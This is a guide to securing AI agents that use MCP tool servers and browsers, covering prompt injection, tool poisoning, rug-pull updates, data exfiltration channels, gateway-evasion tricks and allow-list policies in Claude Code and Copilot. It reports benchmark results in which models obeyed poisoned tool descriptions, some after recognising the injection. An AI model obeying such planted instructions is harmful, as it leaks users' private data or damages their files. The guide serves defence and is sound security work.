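# Securing tool-using AI agents: allow-lists for MCP servers, trust prompts and browser access

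## How agents reach tools and browsers, and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model that an application, called the host, has connected to tools. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, such as to search a mailbox or edit a file, the host carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Coding agents and chat apps are the most common hosts.

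Agents reach the outside world mainly through tool servers and web browsers. A tool server is a program that offers the agent tools such as "search email" or "query this database". Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A browser agent reads pages and clicks, types and navigates much as a person would, often in a browser where the user has already signed in to their accounts.

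Both are now ordinary consumer technology. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's July release announcement, developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the kits, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a better indication, reporting that the company's directory has over 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day.

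### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat app connected to a weather server whether to take a coat to San Francisco. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes each stage of this kind of call to a server.

Before the question arrives, the host requests a list of tools from the server through a component called a client. The host runs one client for each server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The weather tool here is named `weather_current`. It requires a location and optionally accepts a choice of units.

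The host merges the tool lists from all its servers into one registry and places it in the model's context, the text the model works from, so that the model can identify the available tools. Each server's author writes its tool descriptions, so a hostile author can hide instructions in them that reach the model before any tool is called.

The model then reads the user's question, picks a tool and writes out a call: `weather_current`, San Francisco, imperial units. The call is only a request until the host acts on it, so this is the natural place for a check. The host can run the call, refuse it or ask the user. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them, because arguments can carry private data out. Both recommendations use the word "SHOULD", which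 in a technical standard leaves implementers room to do otherwise. In the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes the word binding only in capitals.

If the call goes ahead, the server runs it and returns a result (68°F, partly cloudy). The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. A long task can repeat this loop many times, and each result can bring outside text into the context. A temperature reading is harmless, but an email search can return anything that people have chosen to send the user.

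A browser agent works in a similar loop. The host gives the model the page's text or a screenshot, the model replies with a click or text to type, and the host performs the action and adds the new page to the context. The browser has no list of tools with declared arguments. A click may open a menu or place an order, depending on the page.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's machine. The host launches it with a start command and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that an operating system gives every process. The server runs with the user's privileges, so unless something confines it, it can read the user's documents and saved keys even if its tools don't need them. It can do so as soon as it starts, before the model has called any tool.

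A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the host connects to it at a web address. The server cannot browse the user's disk, but it receives everything the model puts into the arguments of a call, and it can use any account access the user has granted it. Its operator can also change the code at any time without the user seeing the change.

Whether a local or remote server is safer depends on the threat. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends always preferring a local server for private data, since this reduces the risk of leaks. That seems right if somebody has checked the server's code, but an unchecked local server is a stranger's program running inside the user's account. A local server can also usually open its own network connections, so the data may still leave the machine.

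### What the July 2026 revision changed

The current revision of MCP is dated 2026-07-28, the day it was released. Under the previous revision, a host began with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session ID that every later request had to include. Both were removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the change list for the final text. Each request now includes its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must not rely on information from earlier requests.

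A smaller change is more useful for security. Every request to a remote server must now include its method (such as a tool call) and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, the labelled lines that come before the body of a web request. Many organisations route their agents' traffic through a gateway, which can now permit or refuse a call by tool name without parsing the message body. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, said when the revision came out that platform teams had previously had no clean way to authorise one specific call, from one agent on behalf of one user, without also reconstructing the session around it. The foundation added that most enterprises were still running the older revision.

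An obvious way to get past such a gateway is to name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body. Servers are supposed to reject these requests. Model Context Protocol's notes on the May release candidate announced the rule, and the final text defines a specific error for the mismatch. A gateway that does not trust the server has to compare the header and body itself. The change does not help local servers, because stdio messages have no HTTP headers and never pass through the gateway.

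Servers that need to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now give the model an identifier to pass back later. The identifier sits in the model's context with everything else. Under the specification, servers should treat it only as a name and check on every call that the caller is authorized to access what it names.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, email, file or tool result that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. The attacker only has to write something that the agent will later read, and needs no access to the user's machine or the model. Simon Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, where a person persuades a model to break its own rules. A jailbreak may embarrass the company that made the model, but an injection harms the user.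 Willison complains that developers who confuse the two conclude that prompt injection isn't their problem.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not allow an equivalent fix. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to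 approve it may well get approved.

Developers try to restore the boundary between instructions and data by training models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one, marking outside text as data, and running detectors over incoming content. David C thinks some of this is worth doing because it makes attacks harder. But the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data, and an attacker can reword a message indefinitely. He sees a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Willison is blunter about products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker who fails can try again.

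Not every attack works, but whoever sets up an agent should assume that one eventually will, and should ask what the agent would be able to do if it did.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make an agent vulnerable to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

Suppose an agent can read its owner's email and post to the web. A stranger sends the owner an email telling the agent to find the latest password-reset message and post it to a certain web address. When the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent reads the stranger's email with the rest and follows its instructions, and the stranger gets the reset message. The attack succeeds even though every tool works as its maker intended. If the agent couldn't post to the web, the same email might still spoil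 the summary, but the reset message would stay in the mailbox.

Agents can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. If an agent can load an image from a web address, or show a link that the user then clicks, the address can carry stolen text. Willison lists fourteen reports of such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, against products including ChatGPT, Slack and OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel. This is fairly strong evidence for his approach, since the people with the most control over these systems mostly chose to remove a capability rather than rely on the model to resist attacks. Users who assemble their own set of tools have no vendor to do this for them.

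MCP makes it very easy to combine tools this way. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol pointed out that the risk therefore depends on the whole session, not on any one server. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a local tool for running code. An administrator who vets servers one at a time could have good reasons to approve each of those tools and still end up with the trifecta. A single server can also supply all three parts. GitHub's official server could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone may file, and it could open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

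The trifecta covers data theft but not sabotage. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete files if it follows instructions on a web page.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

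Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user can then give the compiler only files that the user already has the right to change.

An agent is in much the same position as that compiler. It holds the user's authority over mail and files, but it takes direction from both the user and, through injection, whoever wrote the page it is reading. Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a model, which he describes as an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that designers should focus on ordinary code outside the model that limits what it can do. He also passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while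 a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent working through mail from strangers would then hold only the tools its owner would give to a stranger, which would rule out much of what people want from an email assistant.

Tool servers can be confused deputies too, when they mishandle access tokens or act on forged requests.

### What MCP leaves to the host

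The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of messages but not which servers a host should trust. The 2025 specification acknowledges that the protocol "cannot enforce" its own security principles. In May 2026, the NSA similarly found that security depended on the discipline of implementers rather than on guarantees in the protocol. The July revision gives gateways better information to act on, but it does not indicate which servers deserve trust. According to the protocol's maintainers, most hosts trust any server the user has installed.

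Whoever sets up the agent has three decisions to make. The first is which servers may connect. The host can check a server's endpoint, meaning the web address of a remote server or the start command of a local one, against a list. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify the name a server reports for itself, and that implementers should not base security decisions on it.

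Designers must also decide what to ask the user to trust. A dialog can cover a single call, a server, or a whole project folder, including every server its files define. For a local server, the timing of the dialog matters as much as its wording, because asking after the process has started is too late.

The last is what a browser agent may access. The same-origin policy in browsers stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that operates the browser like a user can read from one site and type into another. A signed-in browser can supply the whole trifecta by itself, with private mail in one tab, a stranger's page in another, and a form on either that can send data out.

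## Vetting a tool server before approving it

The developers of the software between models and tool servers mostly don't see vetting as their responsibility. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes five security reports filed with four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that its documentation for AutoGen, a framework for building agents, already describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service. That position is defensible for the maker of a software library, but it leaves the vetting to whoever sets up the agent.

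A review should establish who publishes the server, what code it runs or what address it is served from, which tools it declares, which credentials it needs, whether its results include text written by strangers, and how it updates. The order matters a little because some of the later evidence is only as trustworthy as the publisher.

### Who publishes it

The reviewer should find out who controls the server and confirm through that person's or organisation's own website that the listing is theirs. Anyone can publish to a registry, a public catalogue of servers. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), registries lack effective security checks, so attackers can impersonate a known server or hijack an existing listing. Many registries hold only a link to code stored elsewhere, so anyone who gains control of the link's destination can change what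 users install.

A registry entry is not good evidence that a server works. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 local servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 48.8% completed the opening handshake. Another 13.3% needed credentials, which is not a defect, but 37.5% failed to start. The NSA advises organisations to choose maintained projects and notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

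Directories run by AI companies are more selective, though they check less than a user might assume. Anthropic labels the third-party servers, or "connectors", in its directory as Verified or Community. By default, a submission gets an automated scan for policy compliance and a Community listing. For the Verified label, reviewers also test that each tool works. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools after the review. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* adds that the company does not audit the security of any MCP server. The directory ranks connectors by usage, so a high position indicates only popularity. Unlike the open MCP Registry, the directory does not require publishers to prove that they own a web domain.

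A Verified label is decent evidence that a server's tools work, but weak evidence that they are safe. Proof of domain ownership helps identify the publisher, though a dishonest publisher can own a domain too.

### What code or address is behind it

For a local server, the reviewer needs the exact package that the start command will run, because the public repository linked from the listing may contain different code. The NSA recommends that organisations with a code audit process apply their strictest review profile to MCP servers. For a remote server, the reviewer usually cannot see the running code and can only check who operates the address and whether the publisher's own documentation lists the same address.

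A code review will mostly find ordinary bugs. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities, most of them rated Critical or High. The majority were command injection (input that ends up running as a command), path traversal (input that reaches files outside the intended folder) or remote code execution. These are old problems, but they are worse in a tool server because a model writes the input, and a stranger's web page may have influenced the model.

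Researchers have measured how common such flaws are in several ways:

- Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers. As Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, summarise their results, 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of poisoned tools.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public registry. The scanner flagged 11.1% for high-severity problems, which fell to about 7.6% after Kraishan corrected for false alarms using 414 hand-labelled findings.
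- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

The first two results are similar partly by luck, because the two teams counted different things. Kraishan's figure consists largely of servers that accept network connections without authentication. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the usual standard for granting access to an account. Lacking OAuth is harmless for a server that offers only public weather data, but much less so for the 687 tools that Padilla found offering shell access (the ability to run operating-system commands) with no access controls.

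These studies mostly measure carelessness. The share of servers with malicious developers is harder to estimate, because scanners can't detect intent and a competent attacker will try to make an attack look like a careless mistake.

Scanners also miss malicious servers and raise false alarms. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports a test on 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected only four of them, and a second scanner, from Tencent, also did poorly. Newer versions may do better. Afsar cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of a sample of scanner alerts. The code is therefore worth reading whether or not a scanner raises an alert.

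### Which tools it declares

The reviewer should get the full tool list as the model will receive it, including every description and argument schema. A host's settings page may show only part of this list.

The main danger is tool poisoning, where an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description or another part of its definition. The description of a seemingly trivial tool can contain instructions to read private files and send them away using a different server's tools. This can work even if the user never asks for the poisoned tool. Attackers can also write the instructions in characters that a model reads but a screen does not display. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, includes this trick among its examples. The reviewer therefore needs a viewer that reveals invisible characters.

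Hosts rarely catch this themselves. Huang and colleagues tested seven major MCP applications and found that five did no static validation of the definitions they received, so the text reached the model uninspected.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

Huang and colleagues report that MCPTox, an early benchmark, tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. But MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the malicious call, whether or not the call had any effect.

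In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups (eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface), 9,720 combinations in all. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and a malicious one with poisoned definitions, planted a secret in a shared folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and let its tool calls run. They then checked whether the agent made a call that served the attacker and whether any traffic reached a machine they controlled.

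The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. This average depends heavily on which models the researchers happened to include, so the spread is more useful:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

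The planted secret verifiably reached the researchers' machine in 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful. In most of the others, the secret could not have reached it because the attack only read a file or used a dummy tool that recorded the call without sending anything.

Choosing a resistant model clearly helps, but I would not read 0.4% as the chance that a new attack works.

The scenarios all came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and each run was a single short exchange. Recognizing an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

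None of the frameworks deliberately inspected descriptions, but Pydantic AI did better than most by accident because it won't load two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a name from the legitimate one. A reviewer can check for duplicate names by hand. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, but it rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so somebody still has to read the text. Descriptions in a language the reviewer can't read need to be translated first, since attacks that switched into Chinese or German succeeded 66% of the time.

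### What tool annotations are worth

A tool definition can also include annotations that describe the tool's behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool as making no changes, and `destructiveHint` marks it as making changes that may be destructive. The server's author writes these annotations and the protocol doesn't check them, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers decided to call every tool annotation, such as "read-only", a hint and to require hosts to distrust it unless it comes from a trusted server. During the design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust. Annotations are useful after vetting, for example to decide which calls need the user's approval, but they can't count in a server's favour during it. If the code of a "read-only" tool writes to a database,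 that counts against the server, because the author was either careless or dishonest.

Missing annotations are no cause for suspicion, since Afsar found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in the random sample had none. The protocol's defaults rightly treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive.

### Which credentials it needs

The reviewer should compare the permissions a server requests with the tools it declares. A server that only summarises a calendar does not need permission to delete events, and a publisher who asks for it should have to explain why.

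Some servers offer no option for narrow access. For example, the NSA notes that users of GitHub's server granted it blanket access to their repositories. If the publisher supports a credential limited to one repository or to reading, the approval should specify that credential. Otherwise the reviewer has to judge the server by everything the credential allows, including actions that none of the server's current tools perform, because an update can add a tool that performs them.

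It also matters whose credential the server uses. If every user's requests go through one shared administrator key, the server may do things for a junior employee that the employee isn't allowed to do. This is the confused deputy problem again, and having each user sign in separately makes it easier to avoid.

### Whether its results carry strangers' text

A well-written server with no malicious code can still deliver a prompt injection if it returns text that an attacker wrote. Reading the tool descriptions won't reveal this risk, so the reviewer has to ask who can write the text that each tool returns.

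A company database can contain text from outsiders, such as support tickets typed by customers. The `openWorldHint` annotation is supposed to mark tools that deal with outside parties, and the protocol's maintainers suggest treating anything external to a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. What counts as external depends on where the server runs, so the reviewer can't just rely on the server author's annotation.

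Recording whether a server returns text written by strangers helps identify which servers could complete the lethal trifecta in a session. Rejecting every server that returns such text would rule out email, web search and most other useful servers.

### How it updates

A "rug pull" is a malicious change to a tool after the user has approved it. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, this works because hosts typically remember an approval by the tool's name and do not compare the full definition with the approved one before each call. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, and the agent then exposed the user's messages. Even a careful review at installation would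 have found nothing wrong with the description.

The main defence for a local package is version pinning. The administrator writes an exact version into the start command and records a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The server then keeps running the reviewed code, whereas a command without a version may fetch a newer release. The administrator also has to pin the packages the server depends on, and pinning achieves little if the server downloads more code or tool descriptions when it runs.

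Pinning also blocks security fixes. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of deployed servers with their versions and patch history, so someone notices when a pinned version becomes dangerous.

Pinning does much less for a remote service, because the administrator can pin the address but not the code behind it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in version pinning for tool descriptions. A host can store a hash of the tool list and stop when it changes, which would catch a rewritten description but not a server that keeps its description and starts copying the data it receives. This limitation affects a growing share of servers. Afsar found that the share of the official registry available only remotely rose from 42.6% in mid-July 2026 to 49.7% in late August.

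Legitimate servers also change often, which makes a malicious change hard to spot. Kraishan found that among servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% silently, and 4.2% had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), 54.6% of the tools in the initial versions had been modified or withdrawn by the latest versions.

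The numbers are lower over shorter periods. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 registry entries for 89 days and found that about 11.9% changed in some way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. These descriptions are the registry's own short summaries, not the tool descriptions that reach the model, so the study can't show how long a security review stays valid. Bharti's advice to run a new check whenever the hash changes, and to sweep everything periodically, probably applies to security reviews too. In the study, rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

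### Attested admission

Much of this review is manual, and every organisation has to repeat it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to pass the result of one party's check on to others. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes a product that uses the method.

The server publishes a small signed statement at a standard web address. It names the server, its publisher and its version, and gives the level of sensitive data that the server may handle. The host keeps a trust root, a list of public keys that the organisation has chosen in advance and that nobody can alter while the host is running. Before the first tool call, the host checks that:

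1. the statement describes an MCP server and carries a signature;
2. the signing key is in the trust root and has not expired;
3. the organisation allows that key to vouch for the stated level;
4. the signature matches the contents;
5. the level is high enough for the intended use;
6. the server's address is on the statement's list of permitted hosts, if it has one.

In strict mode, the host refuses the connection if any check fails. A separate list limits which of the server's tools the agent may call.

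Metere had a language model generate 14,378 distinct forged statements, and the host rejected all of them. The model never had a signing key, so it could not have produced a valid signature, which makes the result less impressive. A smaller set of hand-built tests was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied a statement to a host.

A valid signature shows that somebody the organisation trusts vouched for this server at this level, but not how carefully they checked it. The signed statement includes a version number but no hash of the code or the tool list, so the operator can change either without invalidating it. Metere acknowledges that the method does not detect later changes, inspect the data that crosses the connection, or stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer. The method also has no way yet to revoke a compromised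 key online.

For now the proposal can rarely be applied, because public servers do not publish these statements. Metere developed the method to connect an agent to Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers, but even there the host skips the server's statement and uses a locally signed approval instead.

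## Writing and enforcing an allow-list of tool servers

Vetting has little effect if users can still connect any server they like, as they can by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An administrator can restrict them by listing the permitted servers in managed settings, which users and projects cannot override.

### Choosing a pattern

Anthropic describes several levels of restriction for Claude Code, and four of them cover most needs:

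| Pattern | Effect | How to set it in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No servers | Users cannot connect any server | `managed-mcp.json` with an empty server list |
| Fixed set | Everyone gets the same servers and cannot add others | `managed-mcp.json` with the chosen servers |
| Approved catalogue | Users add the servers they want from an approved list | `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` |
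| Deny-list only | Users can add anything except the listed servers | `deniedMcpServers` |

A deny-list alone is the weakest option, because the administrator has to learn about a bad server before blocking it, and the server's operator can move it to a new address the same day. A deny-list works better alongside an allow-list, where it can block a single server that a broad allow-list rule would otherwise permit.

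A fixed set of servers suits an organisation that needs only a few. The administrator places `managed-mcp.json` in a system folder, and Claude Code then refuses any server that a user or a plugin adds. Every user of the machine can read this file, so it should not contain keys or passwords. Each user can sign in to the servers separately instead.

An approved catalogue is probably better for a company whose developers work with many services. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue to browse, so the administrator also has to publish the approved list somewhere, such as an internal wiki.

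Another setting, `managedMcpServers`, gives every user a set of remote servers but lets them keep their own, so by itself it blocks nothing. Its servers load even when `managed-mcp.json` is empty, so an administrator who wants no servers at all has to leave `managedMcpServers` unset. An entry can hold a secure web address but not a start command, so nobody can use this setting to launch a program on every employee's machine.

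### Addresses, commands and names

An entry in either list identifies a server by its web address, its start command or its name.

Address entries cover remote servers and can include wildcards. In Claude Code, `https://mcp.example.com/*` covers every path on that host, as does the same address with no path. `https://*.example.com/*` covers every subdomain, which is safe only if the organisation knows who can create one. Some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard on their domain would admit every customer's server.

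Address matching needs care because people can write the same address in several ways. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference for the coding assistant Copilot, describes how Copilot standardizes addresses before comparing them. Copilot converts the host name to lower case, decodes any percent-encoded characters in it, and removes default port numbers and trailing dots. Without these steps, a user could get past a deny entry by spelling the blocked host differently. Copilot also stops a wildcard in the host name from matching past the slash that ends the host name. Otherwise, a pattern for an approved domain's subdomains could match an address on another domain that contains the approved name in its path.

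Command entries cover local servers. The command and all its arguments must match exactly and in order, so `npx -y server` does not match `npx server`. (`npx` is a common launcher that downloads a package and runs it.)

This match is strict, but the host compares the text of the command, not the code it runs. If the command starts a script that the user can edit, the user can change the code and the command will still match. The command also needs a pinned version, which several of the vendors' examples lack. Anthropic's sample list includes a file-system server with no version, and GitHub's includes a browser server whose command ends in `@latest`. The sample in Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings* also uses `@latest`.

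Allow-list entries can contain variables, such as one for the user's home folder, which Claude Code fills in before comparing the entries with a server. The variables' values can depend on how the user launched Claude Code, so Anthropic recommends literal addresses and commands for any entry that has to be enforced.

A server's name is just a label in the configuration, so a user, or whoever writes a project's configuration file, can call any server `github`. Anthropic and GitHub warn administrators not to treat the name as a security control.

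Name entries can also weaken an allow-list that looks strict. Claude Code ignores them for remote servers once the list contains an address entry, and for local servers once it contains a command entry. An administrator might try to allow only two servers by listing one approved command and the name `github`. Local servers would have to match the command, but any remote server could connect if the user called it `github`, because the list has no address entries.

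A name entry in a deny-list can stop users who aren't trying to get around it. Anthropic still recommends using an address where possible, because the display names of its own connectors can change.

### How Claude Code evaluates a server

Claude Code runs three checks before it loads a server, and repeats them when a user reconnects one:

1. **Merge the lists.** It combines the allow-lists from the managed, user and project settings into one, and does the same with the deny-lists.
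2. **Check the deny-list.** It blocks a server that matches any entry by address, command or name. Nothing can override this.
3. **Check the allow-list.** If nobody has set one, the server loads. Otherwise the server has to match an entry of the right kind.

Because allow-lists from different settings files merge, users can widen the policy by adding servers to their own files. Setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to `true` prevents this by making Claude Code ignore every allow-list except the managed one. Deny-lists still merge, but a user's entries there can only block more servers. The similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` does not lock the server list.

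If `allowedMcpServers` is missing, Claude Code permits every server that passes the deny-list, but if it is set to `[]`, Claude Code permits only the exempt servers. An administrator who removes the last approved server should therefore keep the empty brackets, because deleting the whole line would permit every server that passes the deny-list. A missing deny-list and an empty one both block nothing.

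Several kinds of server are exempt from the allow-list:

- **The organisation's own servers.** These are all the entries in `managedMcpServers`, and those in `managed-mcp.json` that don't use variables. Before version 2.1.259, the servers in `managed-mcp.json` also had to pass the allow-list. An administrator who relied on that to hold some of them back will find that they load after the upgrade, with no notice.
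- **Built-in servers.** These include Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude operate the user's browser, so even an empty allow-list can leave the agent with access to a signed-in browser. The browser needs its own limits. By Anthropic's rules the deny-list does still apply to built-in servers.
- **In-process servers.** These run inside the application that started the session, and they skip the deny-list too. They include the connectors that Claude's desktop app supplies to sessions on the user's machine. Administrators control those from the organisation's claude.ai settings.

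### A worked policy

Suppose a company uses a ticketing service, several internal servers and one local documentation server. Its administrator deploys this policy:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.tickets.example/*" },
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.tools.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@example/docs-server@2.4.1"] }
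  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://staging.tools.example.com/*" }
  ]
}
```

Users then try to connect six servers:

| Server | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, at `https://mcp.tickets.example/v1` | Allowed | The first address pattern covers it |
| Remote, at `https://calendar.tools.example.com/mcp` | Allowed | The wildcard covers this subdomain |
| Remote, at `https://staging.tools.example.com/mcp` | Blocked | The wildcard covers it, but the deny entry takes precedence |
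| Remote, named `tickets`, at `https://tickets.example.net/mcp` | Blocked | No pattern covers the address, and the name does not count |
| Local, started with `npx -y @example/docs-server@2.4.1` | Allowed | The command matches exactly |
| Local, started with `npx -y @example/docs-server` | Blocked | The version is missing, so the last argument differs |

The last result will probably cause the most complaints, because public installation instructions often leave out the version. The administrator can prevent most of these complaints by publishing the exact command next to the server's name in the catalogue.

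If the administrator left out the first line of the policy, a user could allow the lookalike ticket server or the unpinned documentation server by adding an entry to their own settings, but the staging server would stay blocked. If the administrator left out the command entry, Claude Code would block every local server, because the list would contain only address entries, which local servers can't match.

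### When several policies reach one machine

An organisation can deliver managed settings to Claude Code from the claude.ai console, through device-management software, or as a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranks these sources in that order. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that sets anything and ignores nearly everything in the others.

This can remove an allow-list by accident. Suppose a security team installs the list as a file on every laptop, and months later another team uses the console to set a default model. Claude Code now applies the console's policy, which contains no allow-list, and ignores the file. Users can connect any server again, and Claude Code shows no warning.

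Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to prevent this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge`. Claude Code then combines the deny-lists from every source but takes the whole allow-list from the highest-ranked source that has one. The administrator has to put this setting in the highest-ranked source, because putting it in a lower one doesn't turn on merging.

Copilot handles the same situation more cautiously. A server must be on every defined allow-list, and a deny entry from any source blocks it. A forgotten policy can therefore block a server that somebody needs, but it can't override another source's exclusion. That seems the better default, because users report missing servers but rarely extra ones.

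An organisation that uses both Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud and Cowork has to deliver its allow-list by more than one route. The cloud sessions don't read the policy on a user's laptop, and Cowork, an agent in Claude's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never fetches its policy from the claude.ai console.

Managed settings have two further limits. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit a policy file there, although device-management software can keep restoring it. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who installs a different agent. An organisation needs an allow-list for every host its staff use, or a network gateway that checks remote servers for all those hosts.

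### GitHub Copilot's two methods

GitHub offers administrators a strong method and a weak one. The strong method, managed settings, became generally available on 6 August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* announced support in the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line tool and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The policy uses the same `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers` keys as Claude Code, and GitHub's rules would give the same results for the six servers above. Copilot doesn't need the extra line that stops users from widening the list, because a server has to pass every layer of policy.

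Copilot's deny entries do not apply to GitHub's first-party servers, including the built-in GitHub server, so administrators cannot block them with this policy. This matters because GitHub's official server has been able to supply the whole lethal trifecta by itself. In cloud sessions, the lists also do not cover servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using the cloud agent's firewall to block the domains those servers need to start.

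The weak method uses a private registry, where the organisation hosts a catalogue of approved servers and selects a "Registry only" policy. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot then checks only a server's name or ID, and users can bypass the check by editing configuration files. For example, a user can keep an approved ID but change what runs under it. The method is still in public preview, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes it as "not prioritized for development". Its one advantage is that a single organisation within a larger enterprise can set its own policy.

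A registry still helps people find servers. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains how VS Code combines the two methods for the servers that the editor manages. Since version 1.145, VS Code has permitted any server that matches the managed allow-list, even if it is missing from the registry, and blocked registry servers that are not on the list. If a user edits an approved server's configuration, the new address or command must still match the list, which closes the loophole in the registry method.

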